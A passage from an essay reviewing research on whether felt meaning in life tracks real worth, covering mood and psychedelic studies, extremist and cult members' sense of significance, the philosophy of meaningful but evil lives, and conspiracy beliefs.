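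On the other reading, felt meaning is largely a by-product of mood, so whether people say their lives are meaningful depends mostly on how good they feel. This could also explain why some people find meaning in almost anything. In *Positive Affect, Intuition, and Feelings of Meaning*, Hicks, Cicero and colleagues found in a study of 352 people that good mood and a habit of trusting one's intuition together predicted whether people felt they understood ambiguous quotations and abstract art.

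To find out which reading is right, researchers need to change mood and connection separately. If felt meaning is a by-product of mood, it should rise when people become happier for no good reason, and order or connection shouldn't affect it when mood stays the same. If it is a signal, connection should affect it even when mood doesn't change. The happy story supports the first reading, and the tree photographs would have supported the second if the result had held up.

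The photo-identification task that Yang describes may be the best evidence that felt meaning is a signal. People who thought the task would help fight a pandemic found it more meaningful but were no happier. But they were responding to what the researchers had told them, so the signal is only as accurate as the beliefs it depends on.

King and colleagues' last experiment also counts against a pure mood explanation. Some of its 99 students read a passage about how to live, by the Dalai Lama or another spiritual writer, and thought about how it related to their own lives. Others counted the letter *e* in the same passages, from the bottom of the page up so that they wouldn't take in the content. On average, the readers rated their task 4.32 out of 7 for meaningfulness, and the counters rated theirs 2.65. Students in better moods found the reading more meaningful but the counting less meaningful.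 If good moods made everything seem meaningful, they would have raised both ratings.

This result would be more convincing if King and colleagues had been able to change the students' moods. They tried but failed, possibly because of a heat wave and a room without air conditioning, so they had to rely on the moods students already had. Cheerful students may differ from gloomy ones in other ways. Still, good moods may help people notice meaning, or its absence, as well as bias them toward reporting it. *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency* (Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) also concludes that positivity is important for detecting coherence.

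Another test would compare hope with other pleasant feelings. Edwards (2025), in *Hope as a Meaningful Emotion*, argues that there are reasons beyond its pleasantness to expect hope to be related to felt meaning. Researchers could make one group more hopeful and another equally cheerful without raising its hope. If felt meaning depended only on mood, both groups would give equal ratings of meaning. Higher ratings from the hopeful group would suggest that felt meaning depends on what a feeling is about, but they wouldn't show that the hope was justified.

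The two readings are partly compatible, because moods can carry information. Some psychologists think a good mood signals progress toward one's goals. If so, felt meaning could be a by-product of mood and still track that progress indirectly. In King and colleagues' data, mood predicted felt meaning beyond what their measures of goals could explain, but the researchers acknowledge that those measures were rough.

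Even if felt meaning is a reliable signal, it may signal something other than worth. The tree experiment was about order, and Heintzelman, Trent and King counted an arbitrary repeating sequence as orderly. A well-run prison camp also has plenty of order and connection. To show that felt meaning tracks objective worth, researchers would have to vary how much good people really do while keeping their beliefs about it the same, or follow people as they learn the truth. For example, they could tell a clerk that somebody shreds his timesheets unread, keep his spirits up, and see whether his life still feels as meaningful to him.

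### Lego and the shredder

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, did something similar with small jobs, though they measured how long people were willing to work, not how meaningful the work felt. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build Lego figures called Bionicles. Each student received $2.00 for the first figure, $1.89 for the second, and so on, and could stop at any time. For half the students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the other half, in the "Sisyphus" condition, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the pieces for reuse.

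Students who could see their figures accumulate built 10.6 on average, and those in the Sisyphus condition built 7.2. The typical student in the first group stopped when the pay had fallen to $1.01 per figure, compared with $1.40 in the second. Among students whose figures were left intact, fast builders made many more than slow ones, but speed made little difference in the Sisyphus condition, perhaps because even the students who were good at the task had lost interest.

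In a second experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s* and earned five cents less for each successive sheet.

| What happened to each finished sheet | Average sheets completed |
|---|---|
| The experimenter looked it over and filed it under the student's name | 9.03 |
| The experimenter put it on a pile without looking | 6.77 |
| The experimenter shredded it without looking | 6.34 |

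Almost half the students in the first group kept going until the pay reached zero. Students whose sheets were shredded quit only slightly sooner than those whose sheets were ignored, and the difference could be due to chance.

The experiments suggest that people care about more than pay and how pleasant the task is, since both were the same in every group. They don't rule out mood altogether. It is unpleasant to watch someone destroy your work, and the students may have felt insulted. Ariely and colleagues suggest that ordering someone to do something pointless can be a way of showing who is in charge. But anyone who thinks people want only money and agreeable activity still has to explain why it is so unpleasant for students to watch someone take apart a toy they weren't going to keep.

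The students responded to *visible* pointlessness. Ariely and colleagues point out that the work was equally futile in all the groups by any objective standard. Nobody needed ten identical Lego figures or a folder of random letters, and all the students were helping with the same research. A "thin veil over the futility of the task", as they put it, was enough to keep people working. These students were like the clerk who loves his timesheets because he doesn't know they are shredded. The experiments are evidence that people want their work to have a point, and that it is fairly easy to make them feel that it does.

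### Meaningless music on LSD

Richard Taylor imagined a drug that makes Sisyphus love rolling stones, and Katrin Preller and her colleagues ran a somewhat similar experiment with LSD in 2017. Beforehand, participants sorted 30 pieces of music into those that were personally meaningful to them and those that weren't. Preller explains in the University of Zurich's *LSD alters perception via serotonin receptors* that under LSD, pieces they had called meaningless "suddenly became personally meaningful".

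A recent review, *Psychedelic Therapy and the Role of Music*, describes the design. The 25 healthy volunteers attended three sessions at least two weeks apart. They received a placebo in one, 100 micrograms of LSD in another, and LSD with ketanserin in the third, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Ketanserin blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, a protein on brain cells that LSD stimulates. LSD raised the ratings of neutral and meaningless music compared with the placebo, but not when the volunteers had also taken ketanserin.

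The ketanserin result identifies part of the mechanism that LSD acts on, but it doesn't show what that mechanism normally responds to, or whether it responds accurately. So it doesn't follow that felt meaning is just brain chemistry and tracks nothing. Eyesight depends on brain chemistry too, and it is usually accurate even though LSD can make people see things that aren't there.

It is also hard to say whether the listeners were wrong. "Personally meaningful" describes a relation between a person and a piece of music, and a drug might help someone hear something good in free jazz that she had missed. Wolf leaves this possibility out of her two explanations of the drugged Sisyphus, presumably because there is nothing good to find in rolling a stone up a hill. It would help to know whether the listeners still valued the music once sober. They also rated only songs, not how meaningful their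 lives were.

### Months after psilocybin

In studies of psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, researchers often ask people to compare the experience with everything else that has happened to them, so the ratings come closer to judgments about whole lives. *Meditating on psychedelics*, a study of a different psychedelic, uses a typical scale that runs from "no more than routine, everyday experiences" to "the single most meaningful experience of my life".

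Many people rank a psychedelic session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. In the placebo-controlled study *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects* (2025), 13 of 39 participants placed the session in their top five. In *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* (2026), people took psilocybin for the first time and then lay in a brain scanner. The next day, half of them ranked the experience among the most meaningful they had ever had. According to *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* (2025), researchers followed one group of cancer patients for up to four and a half years, and between 71% and 100% still ranked their session among the most meaningful or significant experiences of their lives.

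A person can have a very meaningful afternoon without thinking that her life is meaningful. *Enhanced meaning in life following psychedelic use* (Roseby, Kettner and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked at scores on the MLQ's presence scale, which runs from 5 to 35, in three groups.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People at psilocybin or ayahuasca retreats | 20.4 | 24.3 after four weeks and after six months |
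| Healthy volunteers, 25 mg of psilocybin | 21.1 | 24.5 after two weeks |
| Depressed patients, psilocybin | 12.3 | 19.6 after six weeks |
| Depressed patients, escitalopram | 12.7 | 16.9 after six weeks |

These changes are large, half a standard deviation or more, but each study has weaknesses. The retreats had no comparison group, and the number of people who answered fell from 843 before the retreat to 141 after six months. Those who felt the retreat had changed their lives may have been more willing to keep answering. The 28 healthy volunteers didn't improve after a 1 mg dose of psilocybin, which served as a placebo. But they all took it first, and most people can probably tell whether they have had a full dose.

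The 59 depressed patients were in a randomized trial, which makes their results the most informative. The group that took escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, also improved, and the difference between escitalopram and psilocybin wasn't statistically significant. An earlier analysis of the same trial had found significantly greater improvement with psilocybin. Both groups also had psychological support, which may explain part of the improvement.

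In the retreat group, people whose felt meaning increased also tended to report better general well-being (a correlation of 0.61 after four weeks). The increase was much more weakly correlated with how mystical the experience had been (0.24). This fits the by-product reading, on which people who feel better rate everything higher, including the meaning in their lives. But recovering a sense of meaning could also have made them feel better.

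The psychedelic studies show that felt meaning can stay higher for months, whereas King and colleagues and Heintzelman, Trent and King measured it within minutes of the story or the photographs. King and colleagues found that good mood did not predict felt meaning two years later, though they note that this may have been too long a gap. The effect of mood on felt meaning may fade within hours.

However, the longer studies don't hold the rest of a person's life constant. In the 2025 placebo-controlled study, people reported more positive changes in their behavior, mood and attitudes after psilocybin than after the placebo. Someone who makes up with her brother after a retreat may be right that her life has become more meaningful.

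An increase in felt meaning can also correct a mistake. A depressed nurse whose score rises from 12 to 20 after treatment, as the average patient's did with psilocybin, may be able to see again that her work is worthwhile. To show that a false sense of meaning can last, researchers would need people who spend months or years on something worthless and still find it deeply meaningful. In these experiments, nobody counted *e*'s or rebuilt the same Lego figure for more than one session.

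## Felt significance in extremist groups and cults

Some people spend years on a cause that almost everyone else considers worthless or evil, and say that nothing they have done has meant more to them. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right extremist who killed 77 people in 2011, wrote that he had never felt he had done "anything more meaningful" (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016, *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*). If members of violent movements and cults often feel this way for years, a sense of meaning can last without objective worth, even in people who do great harm.

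Psychologists have mostly studied why people join extremist groups and cults or turn to violence. Many think that people who feel they don't matter are especially likely to do so. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that members find their lives more meaningful after joining, because a group can attract people who feel insignificant and still disappoint them.

### Need, narrative and network

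The leading theory comes from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his collaborators. *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario et al., 2022) describes a universal need to matter and to merit respect. People satisfy it by living up to values they share with people whose respect they want. Like hunger, the need affects behavior only when something activates it. That can be a loss of significance, such as humiliation, rejection or failure, or a chance to gain it, for example by becoming a hero.

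How people act on the need for significance also depends on a narrative about what kind of action earns respect, and on a network, the group that vouches for the narrative and rewards those who live up to it. A young man who has lost his job might volunteer at a food bank, enlist in the army or join a militia, depending on whom he knows and what they admire. In *The Making of Violent Extremists*, Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues (2018) argue that in the violent case, the narrative presents violence as an appropriate way to serve a cause, and the network makes it seem morally acceptable.

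Two experiments that Kruglanski and colleagues describe support this part of the theory and show that the same need can lead to kindness or to violence. In one, Dutch adults rated how much their friends and family valued volunteering, and the researchers then frustrated some of them as they pursued a goal. The people most willing to help refugees were those who had been frustrated and whose friends and family valued volunteering. In the other, American adults read either that college-educated Americans supported military intervention in Syria or that they opposed it. Frustration made people more likely to voice whichever view they had been told was normal.

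The theory is about *social* worth, which depends on what a group admires, rather than objective worth. Kruglanski and colleagues stress that two narratives can satisfy the same need and still be morally very different, since one may encourage compassion and the other justify atrocities.

### Does feeling insignificant draw people in?

Jasko and colleagues tested the theory on 1,496 people in the United States whom researchers had identified from court documents, newspapers and other public sources. Nearly all were far-left, far-right or Islamist extremists. About 62% had been involved in violence such as murder, assault or armed robbery, and the rest in nonviolent activity such as money laundering or tax fraud. Jasko and colleagues asked whether the violent ones had suffered more setbacks.

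The odds of violence were 4.32 times as high for people at the top of an index of economic failure (unemployment, an irregular work history and low social class) as for those at the bottom. When Jasko and colleagues controlled for radical friends and relatives, age, education, criminal record and other factors, the ratio fell to 2.81. At that ratio, someone with a 50% chance of being violent at the bottom of the index would have a 74% chance at the top. Trouble with both romantic relationships and friendships had a similar effect, with a ratio of 3.45.

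The odds of violence were also less than half as high for extremists whose friends had broken the law nonviolently as for those whose friends were violent. Having radical relatives made no significant difference. The link with friends fits the idea that a network influences its members, but someone already drawn to violence may also look for violent friends.

The data lack information about friendships for 73% of the sample and about work history for 68%. Jasko and colleagues estimated the missing values statistically, and got the same pattern when they instead assumed that any hardship not recorded hadn't happened. But reporters probably look harder for a broken marriage or a lost job in the life of a murderer than in that of a tax evader, and neither method would correct for this.

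The study also had no comparison group of ordinary people, so it provides evidence about which extremists become violent but little evidence about why people become extremists. Only 12% of those with known employment status were unemployed, and 65% of those with known social class were middle class.

*The Road to Extremism* (Webber, Babush and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to measuring how people feel. In its surveys of imprisoned extremists in the Philippines and Sri Lanka, those who felt more humiliated or ashamed tended to hold more extreme views. They also tended to have a greater need for closure, meaning a desire for the kind of definite answers that extremist ideologies offer. But prison is humiliating, so some of these feelings may have come after the extremism.

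To test the direction of causation, the researchers asked Americans to recall a time when someone humiliated them. According to ISSEP's *Living on the Edge*, this increased their need for closure and made Democrats and Republicans more strongly endorse the extreme values of their own party. This supports a causal link between humiliation and stronger opinions, but holding a stronger opinion is very different from joining an armed group.

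Webber also led a study of detained members of the Tamil Tigers, who fought a long war for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that detainees answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and eleven about shame, humiliation and insignificance at the beginning and end of a year. Support for violent extremism fell more among those in a full rehabilitation program, which offered education, job training and psychological and social support, than among those who received minimal treatment. The McCain Institute adds that detainees who came to feel less insignificant also supported extremism less and were less nostalgic for their days in the group.

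If these answers were honest, they suggest that the Tigers had kept some members partly by making them feel significant, and that learning a trade or earning a diploma could give them the same feeling. But the Tigers had lost the war, and the government they had fought was holding them. The Tamil association Ilankai Tamil Sangam notes in a critical article, *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, that participants also reported more goodwill toward that government. Detainees who wanted to go home had good reason to report goodwill whether or not they felt it.

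These are some of the best-known tests. *The Significance Quest Theory and the 3N Model*, a systematic review, found 84 quantitative studies in 31 reports. It also found that researchers had measured need, narrative and network in very different ways, so the studies may not all be about the same thing. Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that humiliation and failure push some people toward extremism, particularly if their friends are already extremists, though most people who lose a job or a partner do not become extremists.

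### Do members find their lives more meaningful?

Significance quest theory predicts that people who live up to their group's values will feel proud and significant. Kruglanski and colleagues illustrate this with Marwan Abu Abeida, a 20-year-old Iraqi insurgent whom a *Time* correspondent interviewed in 2005. He had volunteered to be a suicide bomber, and he said the day he learned he was on the list was the happiest of his life. This is one man's account, given to a journalist before a mission he expected to die in, so nobody could find out whether the feeling would have lasted.

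Kruglanski and colleagues also cite six studies of labor, feminist and environmental activists. Those who did more radical and demanding things for their cause reported a greater gain in significance. In Poland, for example, some environmentalists camped in a forest and chained themselves to logging machines, while others went to demonstrations or gave money. The campers reported more pride and a greater sense of meaning. They may have been more committed to begin with, or have needed to believe that so much discomfort was worthwhile. Many people would also say that protecting a forest is worthwhile, so the result doesn't show that a bad cause can have the same effect.

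People who score high on a scale of the quest for significance, with items such as "I wish I could be more respected", score lower on the presence of meaning. We would expect this of people who want something they lack, but it isn't evidence of how they feel once they have joined a group that respects them.

For *The "Moonies"* (1979), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter and his colleagues gave a 216-item questionnaire to 237 members of the Unification Church, whom outsiders called "Moonies". Members scored below people of the same age and sex on general well-being, but remembered being significantly more distressed before they converted. *Cults and New Religious Movements* similarly reports that members generally say joining has been good for them psychologically, yet long-term members of the Unification Church and another group, the Divine Light Mission, scored below average.

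Both halves of the contrast could be true, since someone can recover from great distress and still be worse off than most people. But converts may also remember their earlier lives as worse than they were, because seeing their conversion as a rescue implies that their lives before it were bad.

Galanter later followed up 305 members who had been engaged to marry. *"Moonies" Get Married* (1986) reports that after three years, 95% were still active in the church and 85% had married partners chosen by its leader. Their well-being was still below that of the general population. Close ties to the group seemed to offset some of the distress these marriages caused.

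The psychologist Michael Langone questions how reliable such samples are. In *Research on Destructive Cults*, he points out that every member cooperated with a survey of engaged couples at a church-organized meeting, but only 66% returned the later questionnaire by mail. Those who didn't reply may have had bad experiences they were reluctant to reveal. If so, the true average was even lower than Galanter found.

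Galanter measured well-being, so these findings don't settle whether members' lives felt meaningful. A person can be tired, anxious and far from home and still be sure that her life has a purpose. Almost everyone stayed for three years, which suggests that the church gave members something they valued, possibly meaning or company. But they may also have stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

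In *Unification Church ("Moonie") Dropouts* (1983), Galanter studied 66 former members. About 36% said they had had serious emotional problems after leaving, although an average of 3.8 years later the group seemed to have settled down. Most were still notably loyal to the sect and its beliefs, except those who had been through "deprogramming", in which outsiders pressure a member to give up the group's beliefs. The deprogrammed members were more negative about the church and had coerced other members into leaving.

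Most of these former members did not regard their time in the church as a delusion. Their judgment depended partly on how they had left. Converts had reason to remember their earlier lives as worse than they were, and deprogrammed members had just as much reason to remember the church that way. A better study would give the Meaning in Life Questionnaire to recruits when they join, several years later and again after they leave, and compare them with people who join a choir or a mainstream church. Until somebody does this, the claim that membership makes life feel more meaningful rests mainly on testimony, evidence from peaceful activists and a plausible theory.

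### Can someone be vitally engaged in a bad cause?

Haidt and Arpaly think human psychology already keeps people from being fulfilled by a goldfish or vitally engaged in lawn mower racing. Extremist groups are a harder case for this view.

A woman who edits videos for a violent movement might have spent ten years mastering a difficult craft and read everything she can find on the movement's history. Her closest friends might work in the next room and admire what she does. Researchers don't seem to have measured vital engagement in people like her, but she would appear to meet Haidt's conditions for it as fully as his student who loved horses. She would also have the intimacy, learning and appreciation that Arpaly thinks the goldfish owner must lack.

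Arpaly could reply that doing harm leaves some other human need unmet. Jasko and colleagues observe that people have to suppress their natural empathy to kill for a cause, and perhaps nobody can do this and be completely fulfilled. But the video editor never has to meet the victims, and Jasko and colleagues also cite research in which people felt less guilt and distress about a violent act when others approved of it.

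If the theory of significance is right, even the trivial cases are less secure than Arpaly and Haidt suppose. On this theory, people feel significant because their network admires what they do. A man alone with his goldfish has no such network, but if a thousand people gave prizes and high rank to outstanding goldfish keepers, some keepers would presumably feel that they mattered a great deal.

### Frank joins the SS

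Philosophers disagree about whether a devoted life spent doing harm can be meaningful. Landau (2011), in *Immorality and the Meaning of Life*, discusses Frank, a character based on an example from the philosopher John Kekes. Frank was a drunkard until he joined the SS, where he now helps to murder a great many people. His life has become focused, he feels content and worthwhile, and he belongs to something larger than himself.

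Landau argues that subjectivists have to call Frank's life meaningful. If a strong desire to roll stones is enough to give Sisyphus's life meaning, as Richard Taylor thought, then a strong desire to serve the Third Reich is enough for Frank. Some philosophers openly accept this conclusion. Paul Edwards held that a person who says his life had meaning "as long as I was a convinced Nazi" could be telling the truth, even though most of what he did was extremely harmful. Kekes thinks that dedicated mass murderers show that immoral lives can be meaningful.

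Adding an objective condition doesn't help unless it concerns morality. Kekes requires that people succeed in what they set out to do, and A. J. Ayer counted a person's standing in society and influence on history, but a successful tyrant can have all of these.

Someone can accept that Frank's life is meaningful without approving of it. They can say that murderers can have meaning, just as they can have intelligence or good taste in music, and that it would have been far better if Frank had stayed a drunkard. This view seems to explain what the SS did for him, but felt meaning explains it equally well. An objectivist can agree that Frank's life came to *feel* meaningful, and that this is why he was so dedicated, without agreeing that it became meaningful.

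Landau argues that a life is meaningful only if its overall worth passes a certain threshold. Moral evil lowers a life's worth, so enough of it keeps the life below the threshold, whatever else the life contains. He supports the threshold claim by asking why people come to see their lives as meaningless. A scientist may never reach the top of her profession, an activist may lose faith in his ideology, or parents may lose a child. In each case, they think their lives have lost something of great worth.

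Kekes could object that these people are judging worth by their own standards, and that by Frank's standards his life is worth a great deal. This is true, but the activist lost his feeling of purpose because he stopped believing that his cause deserved it. If Frank ever came to see the SS clearly, he would probably think that he had wasted his life, or worse, rather than that those years had been meaningful but evil.

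Landau thinks a life can be meaningful without doing great moral good, as Mozart's was, and can include some bad behavior. He considers Paul Gauguin, who left his wife and five children without support to pursue his art, a borderline case. A painter who had to murder people for inspiration would not have a meaningful life on his view.

Kekes also asks why so many people live immoral lives if such lives can't be meaningful. Landau answers that some prefer pleasure to meaning, some are weak-willed, and some wrongly believe that what they are doing is meaningful. The last answer fits committed extremists best, and Kruglanski's theory helps explain this mistake, since everyone whose opinion they value tells them they are right.

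### When the cause is partly good

Frank is an easy case for Wolf, who holds that a project of wholly negative value can't give anyone's life meaning. But many violent movements have aims that are not wholly bad. A Tamil Tiger might have loved his people and wanted to protect them from real discrimination, which seems worth caring about. Wolf treats meaning and morality as distinct, so on her theory his struggle could have given his life some meaning, even if he had no right to fight as he did.

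In his commentary on Wolf, Robert Adams suggests that meaning and impartial morality may be more closely connected than she allows. He considers people who resist evil out of patriotism or some other partial love. Stauffenberg loved Germany, but so did many of the officers who stayed loyal to Hitler. To explain why love of country led to something admirable in his case but not in theirs, we may need to ask what morality permits people to do for what they love.

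Metz builds such a limit into his theory. If the Tiger bombs a crowded bus to win freedom for his people, Metz's ban on degrading sacrifice implies that he gains little or no meaning from it, even if it works. Stevenson has no such ban and weighs benefits to others against harms, so if the bombing somehow prevented a much bloodier war, it could add meaning to the bomber's life. In practice the two theories will rarely give different results, because bombing a bus seldom prevents a war.

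### Below zero

Saying that Frank's life isn't meaningful may seem too mild. Landau compares Hitler with Bill, a 65-year-old beach bum who has spent his life drinking beer, chasing women and reading gossip columns. Bill does hardly any harm or good. Neither life is meaningful, but it would be odd to put them in the same category. Landau suggests that Bill's life is near zero on a scale that continues into negative numbers, and that Hitler's is far below zero. Many other values have negative opposites too. Scenery can be ugly as well as plain, and a person who isn't a hero may be ordinary or a villain.

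In *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters*, Campbell and Nyholm (2015) call anti-meaning the polar opposite of meaning and sketch four theories of it, to match four leading theories of meaning. Hauskeller (2016), discussing their paper, explains that on this view a meaningless life is bad but an anti-meaningful one is worse.

The opposite of meaning depends on what meaning is. The table shows one simple way to reverse the three families of theory, and how the results apply to Frank and to a colleague who does the same work but hates it.

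| Theory | What gives meaning | What might give anti-meaning | Frank | Frank's colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | Caring, fulfillment | Alienation, frustration | None | A lot |
| Hybrid theory | Attraction to something good | Attraction to something bad | A lot | Little or none |
| Purely objective theory | Doing good | Doing harm | A lot | A lot |

The subjectivist row is hard to accept because the reluctant killer comes out worse than the enthusiastic one. A subjectivist might reply that anti-meaning isn't blame, and that the reluctant colleague does have the more wretched life. The hybrid row assigns this colleague too little anti-meaning, although he has killed as many people. A hybrid theorist could avoid this by dropping the symmetry between meaning and anti-meaning. Meaning would then need both attraction and worth, but harm alone would be enough for anti-meaning, and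 enthusiasm would make it worse.

Meaning and anti-meaning could be scored on one scale or on two. Suppose a doctor in an armed group treats poor villagers every morning and builds bombs every afternoon. On one scale, if the mornings are worth 5 and the afternoons −8, his life comes to −3. This loses some information, because a man who slept through his mornings and built fewer bombs could also have a total of −3. On two scales, the doctor's life has both a good deal of meaning and a great deal of anti-meaning. That seems to describe him better, though it gives no single answer to whether his life is meaningful.

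Some philosophers doubt that the notion of anti-meaning is useful, since "immoral" or "harmful" might do just as well. Nyholm and Campbell (2022) defend it in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life*. One advantage is that it allows for harm that isn't a moral failing. A conscientious engineer might spend forty years on a chemical that nobody expected to poison rivers, but does. She has done nothing wrong, but on a purely objective theory her work may have made her life worse than meaningless.

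Anti-meaning also makes the problem with self-reports more serious. The man who copies out *War and Peace* reports more meaning than his life has. Frank's error is worse, because his score rises as the meaning in his life falls. He might have circled 2 out of 7 as a drunkard, when the meaning in his life was near zero, and might circle 6 as an SS man, when it is far below zero. Anyone who used these scores to judge whether joining had made his life more meaningful would get the direction of the change wrong.

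### Friendship inside the group

Some of what members find in these groups is real and good. ICSVE, a center that studies violent extremism, lists belonging, friendship, purpose, dignity, adventure and romance among what terrorist groups can offer, and notes that some recruits come for these and only gradually accept the ideology. Purpose and dignity may be illusory if the cause is bad, but two members can really be friends, and one can really be brave or generous in helping the other.

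Unlike members of death squads, many members of the Unification Church probably spent their days raising money, cooking and looking after children, and did nobody much harm. If the church's teachings are false, members were wrong about what this work was for, but the children still needed looking after. A woman who left after ten years might reasonably say both that the church had misled her and that her marriage to the man its leader chose for her was one of the best things in her life.

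Some of these friendships are less solid than they seem. Kruglanski and colleagues point out that networks tend to reject members who stray from the consensus. If a man's friends would stop speaking to him for expressing a doubt, they may value his loyalty more than they value him. He can't easily find this out while he still believes, because the friendships aren't tested until he leaves. His own report of how close they are is therefore weak evidence.

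In a violent group, real friendship can also do harm. Frank may have shared his last bread with a wounded comrade and sat up with him all night. That was generous, and if he had done it for a stranded hiker, Wolf and Metz could both count it toward the meaning in his life. But it also helped keep a unit of murderers together and helped one of them return to killing.

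## Felt significance from conspiracy beliefs

Frank, the drunkard who found a purpose in the SS, was wrong about what is worth doing. Other people want something good but are wrong about the facts. In 2016, Edgar Welch burst into a pizzeria in Washington with an assault-style rifle, hoping to rescue children from a secret ring of abusers. Hot Air's *He's a former QAnon believer. He doesn't want to tell his story* (2020) reports that the children were never there. Welch had acted on a conspiracy theory, an explanation that blames events on a secret plot by powerful people.

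Some psychologists have argued that conspiracy theories give believers a sense of purpose, because exposing a plot is a chance to make a difference. There is some evidence that believers are looking for meaning, but much less evidence that they find it.

### Searching for meaning without gaining it

The largest test is *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024). It used four yearly surveys of New Zealand adults, with 55,269 respondents in all. Respondents rated two of the five presence items from the MLQ and how far they agreed that official accounts of major world events often hide the truth.

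People who generally agreed more with this statement reported slightly less meaning. Albath and colleagues also compared people with their own usual levels, and found that when someone's conspiracy belief rose above its usual level, their sense of meaning was no higher a year later. The estimated gain was 0.00 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of conspiracy belief, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.01. When people's lives felt more meaningful than usual, they believed very slightly more in conspiracies a year later. This surprised Albath and colleagues, who had no firm explanation for it.

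The study had only one question about conspiracies, and it was a mild one. People can think that officials often hide the truth without having any mission to expose them, and that belief is sometimes true. Yearly surveys would also miss a boost in felt significance that faded within weeks.

Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2025), in *Paranormal belief and conspiracy theory endorsement*, used a fuller measure of conspiracy belief and gave 1,158 people the whole MLQ six months later. Stronger believers scored higher on the search subscale (a correlation of 0.27), which has items such as "I am seeking a purpose or mission for my life", but hardly any higher on the subscale for the presence of meaning (0.03).

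Belief in conspiracy theories may not itself lead people to search for meaning. Many people who believe conspiracy theories also believe in things like witchcraft and precognition, and when Dagnall and colleagues accounted for these paranormal beliefs, conspiracy belief no longer predicted the search for meaning.

A newer study, *Conspiratorial Beliefs and Well-Being* (Denovan, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger link between conspiracy belief and presence of meaning, but only when comparing people who were equally pessimistic and thought equally badly of themselves. In that comparison, conspiracy belief among 615 British adults predicted both more search for meaning (0.22) and more presence of meaning (0.19) four months later. Stronger believers tended to be more pessimistic and to think worse of themselves (0.28 for each), and both went with less presence of meaning (−0.28 and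 −0.30). Multiplying along each of these two paths and adding the results to the direct one gives 0.19 − 0.08 − 0.08, or about 0.03, the same as the correlation Dagnall and colleagues found.

People who believe conspiracy theories report more meaning than equally gloomy people who don't, but no more than people in general. The theories may give people who were already gloomy a sense of meaning they lacked, but if the theories cause the gloom, it cancels out the meaning they add. Denovan and colleagues measured belief, gloom and meaning only once, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

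### A temporary lift

Conspiracy beliefs may make people feel better for a while. Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, used data from 712 British adults who had rated, in the spring of 2020, how strongly they believed that COVID-19 was no more dangerous than flu and that a laboratory in Wuhan had developed it. Those who believed these claims more strongly were somewhat more content that July (0.14, after adjusting for money worries and a general tendency to suspect conspiracies). By the following spring, the link had almost disappeared (0.03).

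The study measured contentment as happiness, hope and satisfaction with life, so it didn't measure felt meaning. People can also believe either claim without suspecting a plot, and someone who thinks a virus is harmless has a reason to be more cheerful. That can't fully explain the results, though, because they were similar when the researchers used the laboratory claim alone.

Other research has not found even a temporary benefit. The psychologist Luisa Liekefett told PsyPost that in two studies, increases in conspiracy belief did not make people feel better over time. Anxiety rose after these increases in the study with shorter intervals but not in the other, so she doesn't conclude that the beliefs make people feel worse.

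Reviews tend to distinguish the appeal of conspiracy theories from their effects. A study of believers' partners, *You lose the person; they're still there but you don't recognize them*, summarizes research suggesting that people turn to these theories to feel secure, understand the world and think well of themselves, and that the theories may frustrate these needs further. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons to believe*, analyzed 971 effect sizes on the motives associated with conspiracy beliefs. Even a very strong link between a motive and these beliefs wouldn't show that the beliefs satisfy it. *Psychological benefits of believing conspiracy theories* is more positive, proposing that the theories add meaning and purpose to people's worldviews, but it describes the benefits as short-term.

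### A story, a mission and secret knowledge

Former believers describe experiences that could easily make a life feel meaningful. Many followed QAnon, a movement built around "Q", an anonymous poster who supposedly had access to top-secret information and predicted the defeat of an evil elite. One former follower, Jadeja, told a reporter that the world had stopped seeming dark and become "a simple place". Everyone else seemed to be living in a dream. Events that had looked like accidents or blunders now seemed part of one story with heroes and villains.

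The story also gives believers something to do. Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025), in *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'*, interviewed four people who had left online conspiracy communities. One described flat-earth believers as a "hive of activity" who were always examining videos and looking for documents. New members made friends instantly by repeating the right slogan.

Secret knowledge also gave these people status. The same interviewee recalled thinking "Now I'm somebody" and feeling superior to people with PhDs. Another, who had never done well at school, said conspiracy theories "made me feel intelligent". This fits significance quest theory, according to which people feel they matter when they live up to a story their group admires.

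These accounts are compatible with the survey results, because the surveys measured belief rather than membership. Most people who suspect that officials lie never join a group or spend much time examining documents. If only the most active members gain a sense of meaning, a survey of the general public could easily miss it. To test this, researchers would have to give the MLQ to people as they join such communities and again later.

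Membership also brings harms that could cancel the gain. The story is frightening because it puts powerful, malicious people in charge of the world. One interviewee was treated like family until breaking with the group, and then received 128 missed calls and a lot of abuse. Former QAnon followers compared leaving to kicking a drug addiction, according to PBS.

### Errors of fact and errors of value

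An error of fact is a false belief about what is the case, such as that a pizzeria holds captive children. An error of value is a false belief about what is good or worth doing. The man who copies out *War and Peace* knows exactly what he is doing, so if he is wrong about anything, it is about its value. Welch was right that abused children should be rescued and wrong that there were any in the building. (Going in with a rifle was a further mistake, about what he was entitled to do.)

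People often make both kinds of error at once. Frank's values were terrible, and the Nazis also told him many lies about Jews. *Psychological benefits of believing conspiracy theories* proposes that believers can use the theories to justify whatever they already think and do. Someone who hates a group may welcome a story about its crimes, and would probably still hate the group if the story were disproved.

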